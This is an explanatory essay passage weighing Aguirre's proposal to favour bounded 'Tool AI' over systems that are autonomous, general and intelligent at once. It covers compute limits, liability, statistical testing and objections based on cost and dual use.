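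Another option is to combine a reliable part with a broad one. Floridi describes a car that has a formally verified braking controller and a neural network that interprets camera images. The proof shows that the brakes respond correctly to the information they receive. But if the network misses a pedestrian, the controller will not brake, which is the correct response to the information it has. The combination works better when a language model writes proofs for Coq to check, because Coq catches the model's invalid steps and an invalid proof wastes only time.

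### Aguirre's case for bounded tools

A guarantee can also be about what a machine will not do. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) uses predictability to define narrow AI. A chess program may make moves that no person could predict, but its scope and behaviour are predictable, since it will only play chess. General AI can be unpredictable in its results, scope and behaviour. For example, GPT-4's makers trained it to predict text, and it developed abilities that they had neither intended nor foreseen.

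A narrow system's limited range of actions is a better argument for narrow AI than the certainty–scope conjecture. KataGo, for example, can't send emails or order chemicals, even though nothing guarantees that it will play well.

Aguirre thinks the main danger comes from combining high autonomy (acting without supervision), high generality and high intelligence. He doesn't propose banning everything that isn't narrow. The table shows how his examples fit this three-part scheme.

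| | Highly autonomous | Highly general | Highly intelligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auction-bidding program** | Yes | No | No |
| **Small language model** | No | Yes | No |
| **AlphaGo** | No | No | Yes |
| **Full artificial general intelligence** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under Aguirre's proposal, systems with two of the properties would need careful management, and people would not build systems with all three, at least for now. Aguirre would enforce this with legal limits on the computing power used to train and run AI. Developers would also be liable for any harm caused by systems with all three properties, even if they had not been careless. They could avoid the strictest rules by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive.

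That leaves "Tool AI", which can include general models of roughly human ability as long as people keep control. For tools that act on their own, Aguirre wants a guarantee, meaning a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide in other safety-critical fields. Testing can supply such a number. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that it fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million failure-free trials that resemble real use. Such trials are easier to arrange for a narrow tool than for a system that people use for all kinds of tasks.

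Aguirre also hopes for mathematical proofs of particular properties, for example that a person can always shut the system down. He says such proofs are possible today only for simple properties of quite short programs, though AI may help extend them.

The case for the proposal depends on how much people can achieve without full general AI. Aguirre thinks they can get almost everything they want from AI without it, since many of the best systems for scientific prediction are specialised. AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-4. He argues that physicists and biologists already exist, so AI can give them better tools instead of replacing them. The success of narrow programs in predicting weather and protein structure supports him.

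Aguirre adds that waiting is safer than rushing. People who delay can still build general AI once they know how to control it, but they may not be able to undo a disaster. He accepts that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this a real drawback. The delay would do the most harm to people who are already ill, and they may weigh the risks differently.

### Objections to the proposal

A narrow system can be dangerous, because narrowness limits the kinds of harm it can do but not how serious they are. A program that only designs molecules might design poisons as well as medicines, and one that only finds flaws in software could help attackers as much as programmers. Aguirre compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger to argue that a tool isn't automatically safe. He worries that AI tools could help someone make chemical weapons without hiring a team of chemists, and he wants strict limits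 on which powerful models companies release to the public.

AlphaFold took relatively little computing power to train, which also suggests that limits on computing power address general AI better than dangerous narrow AI. A harmful specialised program might need just as little, and it would then fall far below any limit meant for the largest models.

Aguirre concedes that increasing one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that a very capable general model may be easy to turn into an autonomous agent. Changing the harness around a finished model can also greatly improve its performance, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. A regulator who had approved a model as a passive tool would still have to check what people later connected to it.

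Regulators would also need a way to measure generality, because a company's legal liability could depend on it. Aguirre lists Siri, Apple's voice assistant, as a narrow system and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games, as a general one. But Siri could easily count as the more general of the two if generality were measured by the range of everyday requests a system can handle.

Cost may push people towards general models even when a specialised program would do. Suppose a specialised program costs £200,000 to build and 1p per job, while a general model needs no development and costs 50p per job. The specialised program saves 49p per job, so it pays for itself only after about 408,000 jobs. A weather service could justify that, but a small theatre with a dozen contracts to check each year could not. Much office work consists of jobs too varied or too rare to justify their own program.

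The cost of running large models, however, favours narrow systems. In chess, Stockfish is free, while a general model is expensive to run and plays much worse. Aguirre points out that companies already produce smaller, more specialised models from large ones to save money. These would suit his proposal, but somebody has to build a general model first. He would allow that up to a limit, and suggests spending perhaps half of a fixed computing budget on general training and half on a narrow set of skills.

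Aguirre gives driving as an example of a narrow task that needs wide knowledge. A fairly small system can drive reasonably well, but driving reliably enough to be safe requires extensive understanding of the world. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road slows down because a child may be running after it, and that knowledge has nothing to do with steering. For such a task, a machine that knows more about the world outside its task may be more reliable, whereas the conjecture implies it would be less reliable.
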